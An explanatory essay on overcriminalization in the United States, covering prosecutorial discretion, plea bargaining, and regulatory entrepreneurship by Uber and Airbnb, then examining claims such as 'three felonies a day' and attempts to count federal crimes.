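Police sometimes choose a target first and then look for a violation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites *United States v. Foreste* (2015), in which an officer testified that he had set out to stop a particular vehicle by finding a traffic violation if at all possible, which he did. The Supreme Court had already held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that police may stop a driver for any traffic violation they observe, whatever their real motive. Jackson's premise fits traffic law especially well, because almost every driver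 breaks some rule on almost every trip.

### Why criminal codes keep growing

Jackson took the crowded law books for granted. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, traced them to the incentives of the people who write and use criminal law. Stuntz put more weight on a tacit alliance between legislators and prosecutors than on the usual explanation, that voters reward toughness. He thought the usual explanation was incomplete because codes had also grown when voters were not especially punitive.

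A legislator who votes for a new crime gets credit for responding to whatever is in the news. The vote carries little political risk, because no prosecutor has to use the statute, and if one does use it against a sympathetic defendant, voters will mostly blame the prosecutor. A vote to repeal a crime, however, lets an opponent call the legislator soft on crime. Legislators therefore keep adding offenses, including some they would not want anyone to enforce strictly.

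Prosecutors gain power because a new crime can leave out whatever was hard to prove in the old one. It may be hard to prove that someone with a bag of cocaine meant to sell it. Florida prosecutors don't have to prove this if the bag holds 28 grams or more, because knowingly possessing that much counts as trafficking. The rule makes dealers easier to convict, but it also covers heavy users who keep that much for themselves, so the prosecutor, rather than a jury, decides whom to treat as a dealer. Stuntz therefore calls prosecutors "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers".

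Overlapping crimes also strengthen the prosecutor's position in plea bargaining. Suppose a defendant faces one charge that carries four years, with a 50% chance of conviction at trial. The expected sentence is two years, so a defendant who cares only about the average would refuse an offer of three. The prosecutor now adds a second charge for the same conduct, which also carries four years but is easier to prove, with a 90% chance of conviction. If the judge would impose the sentences one after the other, the expected total is

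(0.5 × 4) + (0.9 × 4) = 5.6 years

and three years looks like a bargain. If the sentences would run at the same time, the expected total is still at least 3.6 years, because the defendant will very probably be convicted of something. The defendant has done nothing more, and the legislature has not raised the penalty for the original crime.

In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to threaten a defendant with a much harsher charge if he refused to plead guilty. Kentucky prosecutors had charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged check for $88.30, which carried two to ten years in prison. They offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty, and said they would otherwise charge him as a habitual offender, which meant a mandatory life sentence because he had two earlier felony convictions. Hayes refused, lost at trial and was sentenced to life. The Court upheld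 the sentence 5–4, reasoning that such threats are part of plea bargaining as long as the defendant is free to refuse and the evidence supports the charge.

Judges seldom limit broad statutes, partly because so few cases go to trial. When a court does read a statute narrowly, the legislature can also undo that reading. The Supreme Court held in *McNally v. United States* (1987) that the mail fraud statute did not protect the public's right to honest government, and Congress wrote that right into law the next year. Stuntz therefore wanted the Court to put constitutional limits on what legislatures may define as a crime, which it has rarely done outside areas such as speech and sexual privacy.

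The case of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, brought this argument to a technical audience. Federal prosecutors charged Swartz after he downloaded millions of academic articles through MIT's network, and announced in 2011 that he faced up to 35 years in prison. The US attorney, Carmen Ortiz, later said her office had offered to recommend six months if he pleaded guilty. According to Techdirt's *'Under American Law, Anyone Interesting Is A Felon'* (2013), the prosecutor insisted that he plead guilty to every count. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before trial. In an article excerpted in Joho the Blog's *Tim Wu on prosecuting Aaron*, Wu complained that Ortiz's office had relied on a reading of the computer crime statute that might cover everyone who uses a computer. But investigators had found a laptop downloading the articles in an MIT wiring closet before they knew whose it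 was. Because they started from the conduct rather than the person, the case supports Stuntz's account of bargaining more than Jackson's fear of picking the man.

### Fair notice and the guilty mind

Critics also argue that it is unfair to punish people who could not reasonably have known they were breaking the law. American courts enforce part of this principle by striking down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), police had arrested four people for "prowling by auto" on their way to a nightclub, under a vagrancy ordinance that also covered "habitual loafers". The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because ordinary people could not tell what it forbade and it let police arrest whomever they liked.

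The vagueness doctrine helps much less with a law that is clear but obscure, or one that officials have ignored for decades. The Heritage Foundation's *Doing Violence to the Law* (2011) argues that there are too many federal offenses, over 4,450, for Americans to be familiar with everything they forbid. Courts generally answer that ignorance of the law is no excuse. That rule is reasonable for theft, which everyone knows is wrong, and for a chemical company that can pay a lawyer to read the regulations. The rule is harder to defend for a harmless act that no one would think to look up, especially if people have been doing it openly for years.

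Traditionally, a crime required a guilty mind: intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. This requirement protects many people who break the law by accident, but some regulatory offenses don't include it. In December 1996 the racing driver Bobby Unser and a friend got lost snowmobiling in a blizzard near the border of Colorado and New Mexico, and spent two nights in the snow. When Unser later asked the Forest Service for help finding his snowmobile, officials charged him with driving it in a protected wilderness area. A federal appeals court held that the government did not have to prove that he knew where he was, and he paid a $75 fine.

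### What the critics would change

Critics propose repealing laws, requiring proof of a guilty mind, and reading statutes more narrowly. Repealing unenforced laws would give fairer notice, but it would do little to reduce the bargaining power that Stuntz describes, which comes mostly from crimes that prosecutors charge every day.

A default guilty-mind rule requires courts to read a guilty-mind requirement into any criminal statute that does not mention one. Ohio went further in 2014 and made new crimes void if they specify no state of mind. Executive Order 14294 (2025) discourages federal prosecution of regulatory offenses that lack a guilty-mind requirement. A rule of this kind would have helped Unser, but it would do less for people who know what they are doing but not that it is illegal, because "knowingly" in a criminal statute usually refers to the facts and not to the law. Requiring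 knowledge of the law would protect them, as it already does in criminal tax cases, but it would also reward executives who avoid asking their lawyers questions. When Congress considered a default rule in 2015, the Justice Department objected that it would weaken laws against unsafe food and medicine.

Courts can also read statutes more narrowly. A law passed after the Enron accounting scandal makes it a crime to destroy records or any "tangible object", and in *Yates v. United States* (2015), prosecutors had used it against a fisherman accused of throwing undersized grouper overboard. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction 5–4, and the lead opinion limited the law to objects used to record information. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that fish were plainly tangible objects, but she also called the statute "an emblem of a deeper pathology in the federal criminal code".

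Reynolds would change prosecutors' incentives rather than the definitions of crimes. Defendants have many protections at trial but very few against the decision to charge them, so he proposes making the government pay the legal costs of people it fails to convict. He also proposes telling juries what plea deal the prosecutor offered. A jury that learned of a six-month offer might doubt that the defendant deserved 35 years.

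### How few of the available crimes prosecutors use

The main scholarly reply is that most of these criminal laws have no practical effect. Klein and Grobey (2012), in *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law*, accept that Congress has passed some 4,500 criminal prohibitions, perhaps half of them since 1970, but they studied federal caseloads since 1940 to see what difference this has made. In 2011, drug offenses accounted for 30% of federal defendants, immigration for 29%, fraud for 13% and weapons for 8%, which leaves about a fifth for every other federal crime. Critics often cite the federal carjacking law, which duplicates state law, but prosecutors used it against only 131 people that year, or 0.1% of the caseload. Klein and Grobey found no prosecution or even investigation under another law that critics often cite, which bans misuse of the image of Smokey Bear, the Forest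 Service's fire-prevention mascot.

Klein and Grobey also found that the federal share of all criminal cases had stayed roughly constant while Congress kept adding crimes. Blondel, in *The Structure of Criminal Federalism*, similarly describes federal enforcement as tiny and nearly static for a century, despite almost unlimited jurisdiction on paper. On fair notice, Klein and Grobey conclude that few if any unwitting people have gone to prison through unfair prosecutions, because the Supreme Court has read guilty-mind requirements into statutes that lacked them and narrowed the laws on mail fraud, obstruction and racketeering.

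In *The Federal Criminal "Code"*, a direct response to Klein and Grobey, O'Sullivan calls the code "a disgrace" and argues that the United States has criminalized far too much conduct. The essay begins with facts both sides accept, so they disagree mostly about whether an overgrown code does harm when prosecutors ignore most of it.

The caseload figures are good evidence against the idea that each new statute brings a wave of prosecutions, or that ordinary people run much risk from obscure ones. They are little help in judging Jackson's fear, because a prosecutor who wanted to ruin an opponent would need only one case, which would not stand out among roughly 100,000 defendants. The prosecutor would also rarely need an obscure crime, since fraud and false statement laws cover a wide range of conduct. In 2004, the office in Wu's story convicted Martha Stewart of obstructing an investigation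 into a stock sale and lying to investigators, without criminally charging her with insider trading. That inquiry had begun with suspicious trading, though, and not with Stewart's fame. The figures don't contradict Stuntz either, since drug and weapons cases make up much of the federal caseload, and in those cases overlapping charges and long mandatory sentences give prosecutors some of their strongest threats.

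### Budgets, juries and repeal

Defenders of the present system also point to limits outside the criminal code, such as small budgets that keep prosecutors from charging everyone. These budgets protect the public as a whole more than they protect any one person. Jackson thought limited resources created the danger, because they forced prosecutors to choose whom to charge.

Juries can protect individual defendants. In August 2025 a grand jury in Washington, D.C., refused to indict Sean Dunn for felony assault after he threw a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors then filed a misdemeanor charge, which did not need a grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted him in November. Overlapping offenses had still given prosecutors a second attempt, and Dunn had to stand trial to be cleared. Juries are also least likely to help the people Jackson worried about most, because jurors may share the public's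 dislike of them.

Legislatures do sometimes repeal crimes, contrary to the simplest version of Stuntz's account. States have repealed marijuana and adultery laws, and Congress abolished the Smokey Bear offense and several other minor crimes in December 2020. Legislatures seem to repeal a crime most easily when it is widely mocked or when many voters commit it. Neither condition fits broad fraud and false-statement laws well, and prosecutors value these laws while few voters want to abolish them.

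It is hard to establish how often officials pick a person first and then look for a charge, because they rarely admit it and the same charge can have an honest motive. Dickinson mentions allegations that the Internal Revenue Service targeted conservative groups under President Obama, and critics' complaints that the Trump administration had political motives for its civil rights investigations of Harvard, Yale and Columbia. In 2013, a Treasury inspector general found that the tax agency had used names such as "Tea Party" to select applications for extra scrutiny, but a 2017 follow-up found that it had also used terms associated with the left.

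Jackson looked to the character of prosecutors for protection, and said that the qualities of a good one were as impossible to define as those of a gentleman. In a 2026 essay, the former federal prosecutor Hagan Scotten argues that Jackson's principles will do more than the department's written rules to produce lawyers who do right. That may be true of lawyers who already share those principles, but the constitutional limits Stuntz proposed would also restrain lawyers who don't.

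## The case for enforcing existing law against companies that grow by breaking it

Jackson and Stuntz worried about whom officials choose to punish, but other critics of the enforcement gap worry more about the people it leaves unprotected. Poor victims often cannot get the police to act, while a company with enough money and customers can break a rule for years and then negotiate a more favorable one. These critics want more enforcement, at least on behalf of people with little power and against violators who could afford to comply.

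### Victims whom officials do not protect

Natapoff (2006) argues in *Underenforcement* that lax enforcement of criminal law can wrong people just as harsh enforcement can, and that it tends to fall on groups with little political influence. Often the same people suffer from both. Tuerkheimer (2018), writing about the legal scholar James Forman's history of crime policy, describes marginalized citizens whom the state helped too little as victims and punished too much as offenders. A neighborhood can have many drug arrests and many unsolved shootings, and more drug arrests would not help the families of the people shot.

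According to Vital City's *Cities Aren't Putting Police Officers Where They're Needed Most*, the most violent neighborhoods in Chicago and Washington also have the greatest shortages of officers. Officers may prefer quieter districts, so the shortages need not be deliberate, but they make residents less safe either way.

American victims have little legal recourse when officials fail to enforce the law. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to arrest her estranged husband, who had taken their three daughters in violation of a restraining order. The police did not act, and he killed the girls. State law said that officers "shall arrest" people who break such orders, but the Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce hers. The ruling departs from one of the original aims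 of the Fourteenth Amendment, whose framers wanted states to protect Black citizens from private violence.

Brown points out in *Criminal Enforcement Redundancy* (2018) that victims in England and much of Europe, including Germany, can ask for a review of a decision not to prosecute.

Business regulation also protects people who depend on officials to enforce it, such as passengers, tenants and law-abiding competitors. A company that breaks the rules may have far more political influence than these people, and may have planned from the start to use that influence.

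### Companies that plan to change the law

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use that term for going into a business with a plan that depends largely on changing the law. Most companies lobby to protect a business they already have, but a regulatory entrepreneur starts one that is or may be illegal and bets that the law will change. It doesn't have to break the law while it waits. Google, for instance, developed self-driving cars intending to persuade states to allow them on their roads. But many regulatory entrepreneurs do launch before the law changes, and Barry and Pollman note that a credible promise not to enforce a law is as valuable to them as an amendment.

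Growing by breaking the law works much better with some laws than others. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. In France, Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising a service that used unlicensed drivers, but suspended it within days of police detaining two executives in 2015. State and local rules are easier targets than national ones, because local campaigns cost less and a company that loses in one city can try the next. A mayor cares how many voters use an app, but a federal judge with life tenure or a competitor with a private right of action has no reason to. Napster, the music-sharing service, went bankrupt despite its popularity because record companies could sue it themselves.

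The company has to be able to add users quickly and reach them easily, which a software company can do but an advertising agency that tailors its work to each client can't. It helps if some users are wealthy, because studies of American policy find that laws are most likely to change when high earners want them to. It also helps if other users are not wealthy, because their stories make better advertisements. Uber had well-off passengers, drivers who needed the income, and an app that let it contact all of them within minutes.

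In the sequence Barry and Pollman describe, the company launches without permission and argues that the old rule was never meant for its kind of service. It then grows as fast as it can, often by selling below cost, so that a ban would upset many voters. When officials finally act, it asks its users to complain and lobbies for a new rule that would legalize its business.

### How Uber did it

Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, a service for ordering licensed limousines by phone, and ignored an order from regulators to stop. Lyft and Sidecar began using ordinary people driving their own cars before Uber did. Kang recounts in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) that Uber responded by lobbying local governments to prosecute them, and that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". But in April 2013 Uber announced that it would offer such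 rides itself wherever regulators had tacitly approved them by leaving its competitors alone. Because regulators tolerated these rides, a company that waited for permission would lose its customers to those that didn't. California created a new legal category for these companies later that year.

In Miami-Dade County, customers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber launched its cheaper service, UberX, there in 2014 anyway. It put more than 10,000 drivers on the road and paid the penalties when inspectors caught them. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it to leave. Uber emailed its customers asking them to contact their commissioners. Within days the chair withdrew the proposal, and a bill Uber supported won a preliminary vote 10–2. The county legalized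 the service that May.

Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* puts the fines that Uber and Lyft paid in Miami-Dade at about $4 million. Even if Uber had paid the full amount, it would have come to at most $400 per driver over about two years. Uber usually kept 20% of each fare, so it would recover $400 from a driver's first $2,000 in fares. In Becker's terms, the expected penalty was far smaller than the gain.

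Portland, Oregon, resisted more strongly. Uber launched there without permission in December 2014, and city inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. Uber had a program called Greyball that identified such officials and kept real cars from appearing in their apps. The city sued, and Uber agreed to stop for three months while the city wrote new rules. In April 2015 the city council approved a 120-day trial, and Uber returned legally. The New York Times revealed Greyball in March 2017, and Uber then promised not to use it against regulators again. The program is hard to reconcile with Uber's argument that the law was merely unclear, because it kept officials from gathering the evidence they would have needed for a ruling.

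Uber also won in New York, though not for long. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed capping its growth in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the plan that July. In August 2018, the city council paused most new licenses for app-based cars for a year and required minimum pay for drivers.

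In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning against the city's rules, which included fingerprint checks for drivers, in a May 2016 referendum and lost 56% to 44%. Both companies left, and others that accepted the rules took over the business. Kang cites surveys in which most residents said they managed without much trouble. A year later the state legislature overrode Austin's rules, and Uber and Lyft came back.

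### Airbnb in New York

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travelers, had a similar conflict with hotel and housing rules. A 2010 state law banned renting out a whole apartment for less than 30 days in New York City buildings with three or more units. Thousands of hosts did so anyway. Hughes explains that such rules are hard to enforce because listings don't show an exact address and it is easy to rent out an apartment discreetly in a large building. The city had to find each apartment and prove how it was being used.

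Local Law 18, which the city began enforcing in September 2023, made violations much easier to detect because the city could check a few companies instead of thousands of apartments. Hosts have to register with the city, and booking platforms may not process payments for hosts who haven't. Within weeks, most of the short-term listings had disappeared or switched to stays of a month or more.

Kang attributes Airbnb's defeat to what residents learned from living with it. Some landlords could earn more from tourists than from tenants, so they took apartments off the ordinary rental market, and neighbors complained about noise. A study Hughes cites estimated that Airbnb may have cancelled out half to three quarters of a year's new housing in the city. That is a small share of New York's homes, but the loss fell on people looking for one. Thirteen years passed between the ban and effective enforcement,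 and for most of that time Airbnb and its hosts profited from illegal rentals.

### Why it might be wrong even when the rule is bad

Hughes argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively wrong in a democracy. He uses the term only for openly violating regulations to turn them into dead letters, a narrower meaning than Barry and Pollman's, so his objection would not apply to Google's cars.

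Every business relies on other people to respect its legal rights, for example by not stealing from its bank account or moving into its offices. Many of those rights exist only because the law created them, and the law also sets the terms on which businesses may compete. In Hughes's view, a hotel owner has a right to compete only with others who follow the rules. A company that breaks the rules therefore insists on its own legal rights while ignoring everyone else's, and he compares this to theft.

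He makes an exception for plainly unjust laws, such as those that required racial segregation. Otherwise, he thinks a business must obey a regulation it dislikes if three conditions hold:

- The business depends on property rights that are large or complex, as nearly all companies do.
- Well-informed people can reasonably defend the regulation as just.
- The business has a real opportunity to argue for a change through the political process.

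To show why the political process matters, Hughes imagines a woman named Jane who thinks walkers should be free to cross private land. She starts crossing fields and encourages others to join her, rather than campaigning for a new law. Landowners can't watch every field, so a small minority can make the trespass law meaningless even if most voters support it. Rental rules are vulnerable in the same way, because if a tenth of a city's residents ignore them, persuading the other nine tenths makes no difference.

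The comparison with theft is the weakest part of this argument. In *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a taxi medallion, the transferable permit that a taxi needs in many cities, gives its owner no right to be free from competition. Hughes can answer that Chicago had chosen to allow the new companies, whereas Uber often started operating without a city's permission. The example of Jane is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on thinking of lawful competition as property.

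Hughes also considers a case that favors Uber. Philadelphia's taxi regulator had a reputation for patronage, and there is reason to think medallion owners had a lot of influence over it. Uber started there in 2014 with a plausible argument that the taxi rules did not cover it, and Hughes accepts that this may have justified the launch. But in 2015 a court ruled that the rules did apply, and Uber kept operating until the state legalized the service in 2016. He thinks it should have stopped and petitioned the legislature. The company could hardly claim that nobody would listen, since by 2014 it had hired David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

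### What lawmakers can learn from it

Kang grants that the companies were rich, self-interested and often smug, but argues that their lawbreaking gave voters and lawmakers information they would not otherwise have had. American cities began limiting the number of taxis in the 1930s to bring order to a chaotic trade. By the time Uber arrived, the limits mainly protected medallion owners, and in New York a medallion cost more than $1 million in 2013. Few riders knew the rules existed, and none could tell what a city with many more cars for hire would be like. If Uber had asked first, regulators might have refused before anyone had tried the service. Because Uber launched without asking, riders could judge it for themselves and officials had to decide with the public watching, which Kang calls a quasi-referendum.

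Treating a company's popularity as a vote on the law it breaks makes sense only if the public can also reject the company, and sometimes it did. Scooter rental companies copied Uber's tactics around 2018, but people were tired of scooters all over the sidewalk, and cities restricted the scooters with little backlash. New Yorkers also turned against Airbnb.

Austin fits the argument less well than Kang suggests, because the city held a referendum and the legislature then overrode the result. The feedback is also lopsided. Riders who would lose a cheap service have a reason to complain, and the company gives them a button for complaining. A tenant whose rent rises slightly because of short-term rentals may never connect the two. Information shown in the company's own app, such as the 25-minute wait in New York, is also partly advertising.

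### Where the two arguments part

Hughes and Kang could both accept a launch while the law is unclear. They disagree about what the company should do once an authority says the rule applies. Hughes would have it stop, but Kang approves of Uber's decision to ignore the order in San Francisco, because hardly anyone had yet had a chance to try the service.

Much of this depends on whether a company that obeyed the law would have got a fair hearing. Hughes infers that it would have, because Pennsylvania eventually changed its law. But legislators may have listened in 2016 because Uber had two years' worth of satisfied riders. In Virginia, the motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop in 2014. Hundreds of users emailed the official responsible, and within weeks of the order the state gave Uber a temporary permit. Dutch officials, however, refused to negotiate with Uber while it was breaking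 their taxi law, and it eventually closed its unlicensed service there. Portland is the most useful case, because the city enforced its old rules, Uber stopped, and riders still got a legal trial of the service a few months later. It only partly supports Hughes, since Uber probably got the city's attention by launching illegally.

They also have different rules in mind. Kang concentrates on limits on the number of taxis, which are easy to describe as protection for incumbents. Hughes points to safety, drivers' pay and traffic, and cites a study that found that ride-hailing companies contributed most to the growth in San Francisco's congestion between 2010 and 2016. A city can treat these rules separately. Even if the cap on taxis should have been repealed, that didn't justify letting a company skip insurance requirements or driver checks while officials considered the matter.

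### How regulators should respond

Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, think the argument over whether Uber is a liberator or a predator is partly beside the point, because either way regulators have to decide how rules written for one kind of business should apply to another. They have four basic options.

| Option | What it would mean for Uber |
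|---|---|
| Block | Only taxis with medallions may carry paying passengers |
| Free Pass | Taxi rules go on applying to taxis alone |
| OldReg | Uber may operate, but has to meet the existing safety rules for taxis |
| NewReg | The city replaces the old system with new rules on matters such as safety and privacy |

Biber and colleagues propose that regulators start from neutrality, meaning the law should neither favor nor penalize a company for the way it organizes its business. This counts against Block, which deprives customers of a better service, and against Free Pass, which rewards companies for finding loopholes. Tennessee's attorney general took the OldReg approach in 2015 by concluding that Airbnb hosts owe the same occupancy tax as hotels. Regulators should then ask whether some public interest outweighs neutrality. The law effectively keeps small firms out of hazardous waste disposal,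 for example, because a firm that causes a spill must be able to pay for the cleanup.

This framework is more helpful for choosing a rule than for deciding what to do before the rule is chosen. An agency that does nothing while it studies the problem has given the company a Free Pass, which is what a regulatory entrepreneur counts on. A city keeps control of the decision if it enforces the old rule or grants a short, conditional permit. Portland did the first and then the second.

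Finally, Biber and colleagues suggest that regulators consider people who invested in reliance on the old rules, and compensate them where warranted, so that a city doesn't have to keep a bad rule for their sake. New York taxi medallions had fallen below $200,000 by 2016. Many owners were immigrant drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy one, often from lenders who had helped inflate the price. The city agreed to guarantee reduced loans for them in 2021, after many had already gone bankrupt.

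## How much everyday conduct breaks the law

Uber knowingly broke rules, but critics who fear official power worry more about people who break the law without knowing it. These critics assume that nearly everyone has done something an official could punish. Jackson came close to saying this in 1940 but gave no numbers. Many people who repeat the claim today rely on the title of Harvey Silverglate's book *Three Felonies a Day*.

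In *Three Felonies a Day* (2009), the Boston defense lawyer Harvey Silverglate argues that federal criminal laws have become so numerous, broad and vague that prosecutors can find an arguable crime in a busy professional's ordinary day, then threaten serious charges to extract guilty pleas and cooperation. His evidence is individual prosecutions, and he does not count how many felonies anyone commits. Fawbush, in *Do People Really Commit Three Felonies Per Day?*, finds no rigorous study behind the number. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib, called the book excellent but looked at every page and found nothing to support its title. Henderson's own guess is three felonies a month.

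A reader replied to Henderson that Silverglate calls the claim "only a slight exaggeration" in his introduction, but that the phrase is missing from the promotional blurb. Another reader pointed out that Silverglate was describing professionals, who deal with far more regulation and paperwork than most people. On social media, people now repeat the claim as if it were about the average American.

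The title also conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that most people have at some time committed an offense punishable by jail. The second is that most people commit such offenses every day. The third, and most alarming, is that prosecutors could convict anyone they chose.

### A jailable offense at some point in life

In December 2014 the Yale law professor Stephen Carter wrote that more than 70% of American adults had committed a crime that could lead to imprisonment. He took the figure from Douglas Husak, a legal philosopher at Rutgers. Greenberg (2014), in *Watch out, 70% of us have done something*, rated the claim "Mostly True" for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

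The rating rests mainly on the opinions of law professors. Most of those Greenberg quotes thought 70% was plausible or too low, and they mentioned drug use, drunk driving, unreported income and illegal downloads. Robert Weisberg of Stanford called the number unknowable but plausible. The firmest figure is Greenberg's calculation, from a 2012 federal survey, that about 84 million people, or 37% of those over 20, had used an illegal drug at some time. For the 70% figure to be right, another third of adults must have committed some other jailable offense without ever using illegal drugs.

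Husak's example is shaky. He said that if your spouse brings you your prescribed Vicodin, your spouse is dispensing a controlled substance without a license. But federal drug law lets people possess a lawfully obtained drug for the use of someone in their household, so the spouse is probably safe, at least from federal prosecutors. Sonja Starr, then at the University of Michigan, cited 112 million self-reported episodes of drunk driving in one year, and noted that some drivers would have reported several. In the survey behind that number, fewer than 2% of adults said they had driven after drinking too much in the past month. The episodes therefore add less to the share of people who have ever committed a crime than one might expect from the total.

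Even so, the lifetime figure of 70% is probably about right or too low. Adults have decades to commit one of a great many offenses, and possessing a single marijuana cigarette is punishable by up to a year in jail under federal law. But the figure is an informed guess, and it includes offenses committed at any point in a person's life.

### Speeding and drunk driving

In surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, close to half of US drivers admit that they drove at least 15 miles an hour over the limit on a freeway in the past month. That is well beyond the margin that most drivers expect police to overlook, so the share who exceeded a speed limit at all must be much higher.

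Most of this speeding is not a jailable crime, because many states punish it only with a fine. In Virginia, however, driving at least 20 miles an hour over the limit, or above 85 on any road, is reckless driving, which carries up to a year in jail. Crossing into Virginia at a steady speed can therefore turn a finable offense into a crime, so the number of people who count as criminals depends partly on how each state classifies the same conduct.

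The drunk-driving figures also give a rough idea of the odds of being caught. Police made about 1.4 million drunk-driving arrests in 2010, or one for every 80 of that year's 112 million episodes. The survey counted people who said they had driven after "perhaps" too much to drink, and some of them were presumably under the legal limit, so the odds of arrest for drivers over it may have been somewhat higher.

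### One professor's day of copyright infringement

The best-known attempt to count one person's violations in a day concerns copyright. Tehranian's *Infringement Nation* (2007), an article he later expanded into a book, follows an imaginary law professor named John through an ordinary day. According to Mises Wire's *We are all copyright criminals*, John replies to emails with the original text attached, hands out three new articles in class, doodles the Guggenheim Museum during a meeting and reads a 1931 E. E. Cummings poem aloud to students. He emails his family five photographs that a friend took, and reveals a tattoo of the cartoon character Captain Caveman at the pool. At a restaurant he films friends singing "Happy Birthday" with a painting in the background. He also reads an emailed magazine full of other people's notes and drawings.

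By Tehranian's count, John infringes the copyright in 20 emails, 50 notes and drawings, and 13 other works. Copyright law allows a court to award statutory damages, which an owner can collect without proving any loss, of up to $150,000 for each work. The total is

83 × $150,000 = $12.45 million a day

and, over 365 days, about $4.544 billion a year.

This assumes the maximum award every time. Samuelson and Wheatland explain that Congress meant the $150,000 figure for exceptional cases of willful infringement, although courts have often treated infringement as willful when the person merely should have known better. At the usual minimum of $750 a work, John would still owe $62,250 a day. But owners generally cannot get statutory damages unless they registered the work before the infringement began or soon after publishing it. Almost nobody registers an email or a snapshot, so most of John's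 correspondents could claim only their actual losses, which would be close to nothing. The annual figure also assumes that John infringes 83 new works every day. Courts award statutory damages once per work, so repeated displays of Captain Caveman when John went swimming would count only once.

Tehranian also assumes that John has no defense. Fair use allows some copying without permission, for purposes such as teaching and commentary. The passage that Mises Wire quotes makes an exception for "the notoriously ambiguous fair use defense". Bailey, in a blog post also called *Infringement Nation*, quotes a version that omits the exception and calls John "indisputably liable". Other defenses would help him too. The statute expressly lets teachers at nonprofit schools read works aloud in class, which covers the poem. Courts can sometimes infer permission from how people behave, and Parker discusses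 whether sending an email implies permission to forward it. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the company collecting royalties on "Happy Birthday" had no valid claim to the lyrics.

The count has spread in much the same way as Silverglate's title. Ardia's *A Nation of Infringers?* reported that, by Tehranian's calculation, the average American is liable for $12.45 million a day. Tehranian encouraged this reading by presenting John as an average American, although John's job teaching constitutional law makes him atypical.

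The copyright scholar Peter Menell objects that Tehranian counted the wrong things. In a review of the book, Menell (2012) calls it a distorted "census" of infringement that exaggerates the danger to ordinary users and barely mentions what piracy does to musicians, filmmakers and novelists. Tehranian's John doesn't share files at all. Menell (2011) notes that within 24 hours of the release of Dan Brown's novel *The Lost Symbol*, fans had shared more than 100,000 copies on file-sharing sites. He also points out that inflation-adjusted annual record revenues fell by nearly two thirds between 1999 and 2010, though piracy may not explain the whole decline.

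Menell agrees that copyright infringement has increased enormously. But someone who downloads a new bestseller for free usually knows that the author would object, so the clearest evidence of mass infringement only weakly supports the argument that people break the law without realizing it. These infringements are also mostly civil wrongs. Infringement is a crime only if it is willful and, in most cases, either done for financial gain or above a certain value, so John's 83 infringements probably include no felonies.

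### Counting the crimes in the US Code

No one seems to have counted how many crimes ordinary people commit in a day, but several researchers have counted the crimes Congress has created. *Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) is the most recent count. It was a joint project of the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University.

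Congress has no standard wording for creating a crime, and it has scattered crimes throughout the Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Searching for obvious words doesn't work well. The researchers checked 100 sections containing a form of the word "fine", and only 28 created a crime. One of the others was about accepting works of fine art. They settled on twelve longer phrases, such as "shall be fined" and "imprisoned not more than". Of 100 randomly chosen sections with at least one of these phrases, 98 created a crime. Of 100 sections without any of them, none created a crime.

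The search found 1,510 sections that create at least one crime. To estimate the total number of crimes, the researchers counted them by hand in a sample of sections. They found an average of about three per section in the main criminal title and about four elsewhere, then multiplied these averages by the number of sections. Earlier counts used other methods.

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
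| Justice Department, 1980s | Staff went through the Code page by page | About 3,000 crimes |
| American Bar Association, 1998 | Search for forms of "fine" and "imprison" | 1,020 sections and subsections |
| John Baker, 2008 | Added newer laws to the earlier counts | At least 4,450 crimes |
| Canaparo and colleagues, 2022 | Search for twelve phrases, then an estimate of crimes per section | 1,510 sections, about 5,199 crimes |

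The estimate is less exact than it looks, because finding no crimes in a sample of 100 sections is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The Code has some 47,000 sections without any of the phrases, so a 3% rate would mean about 1,400 more sections that create crimes. The number of missed sections is probably much smaller, but a sample of 100 is too small to show that.

Growth also appears to have slowed. Canaparo and colleagues report about 25 new criminal sections a year since 2007, but they subtracted Baker's total from their own, and the two searches used different terms. Their own method gives 1,413 sections for 2007, so the increase was only eight or nine a year. Congress added 399 sections between 1994 and 2019, 231 of them in the first two years.

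Even a perfect count of these laws would not show how many people break them. One speeding statute makes most drivers offenders, while a thousand statutes on meat inspection would affect few people outside the meat business. The count also leaves out federal regulations and state law, which covers most everyday offenses.

### The lists that federal agencies published in 2026

Crimes under federal regulations are harder to count than crimes under statutes. The regulations fill more than 175,000 pages, and Congress often makes it a crime to violate them. According to R Street Institute's *New Executive Order Offers Promising Solutions on Regulatory Overcriminalization*, estimates range from 300,000 to 400,000 regulatory crimes, and the Congressional Research Service gave up trying to count them. According to Executive Order 14294 (Federal Register, 2025), probably no one knows the number, including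 the people at the Justice Department who enforce the criminal law.

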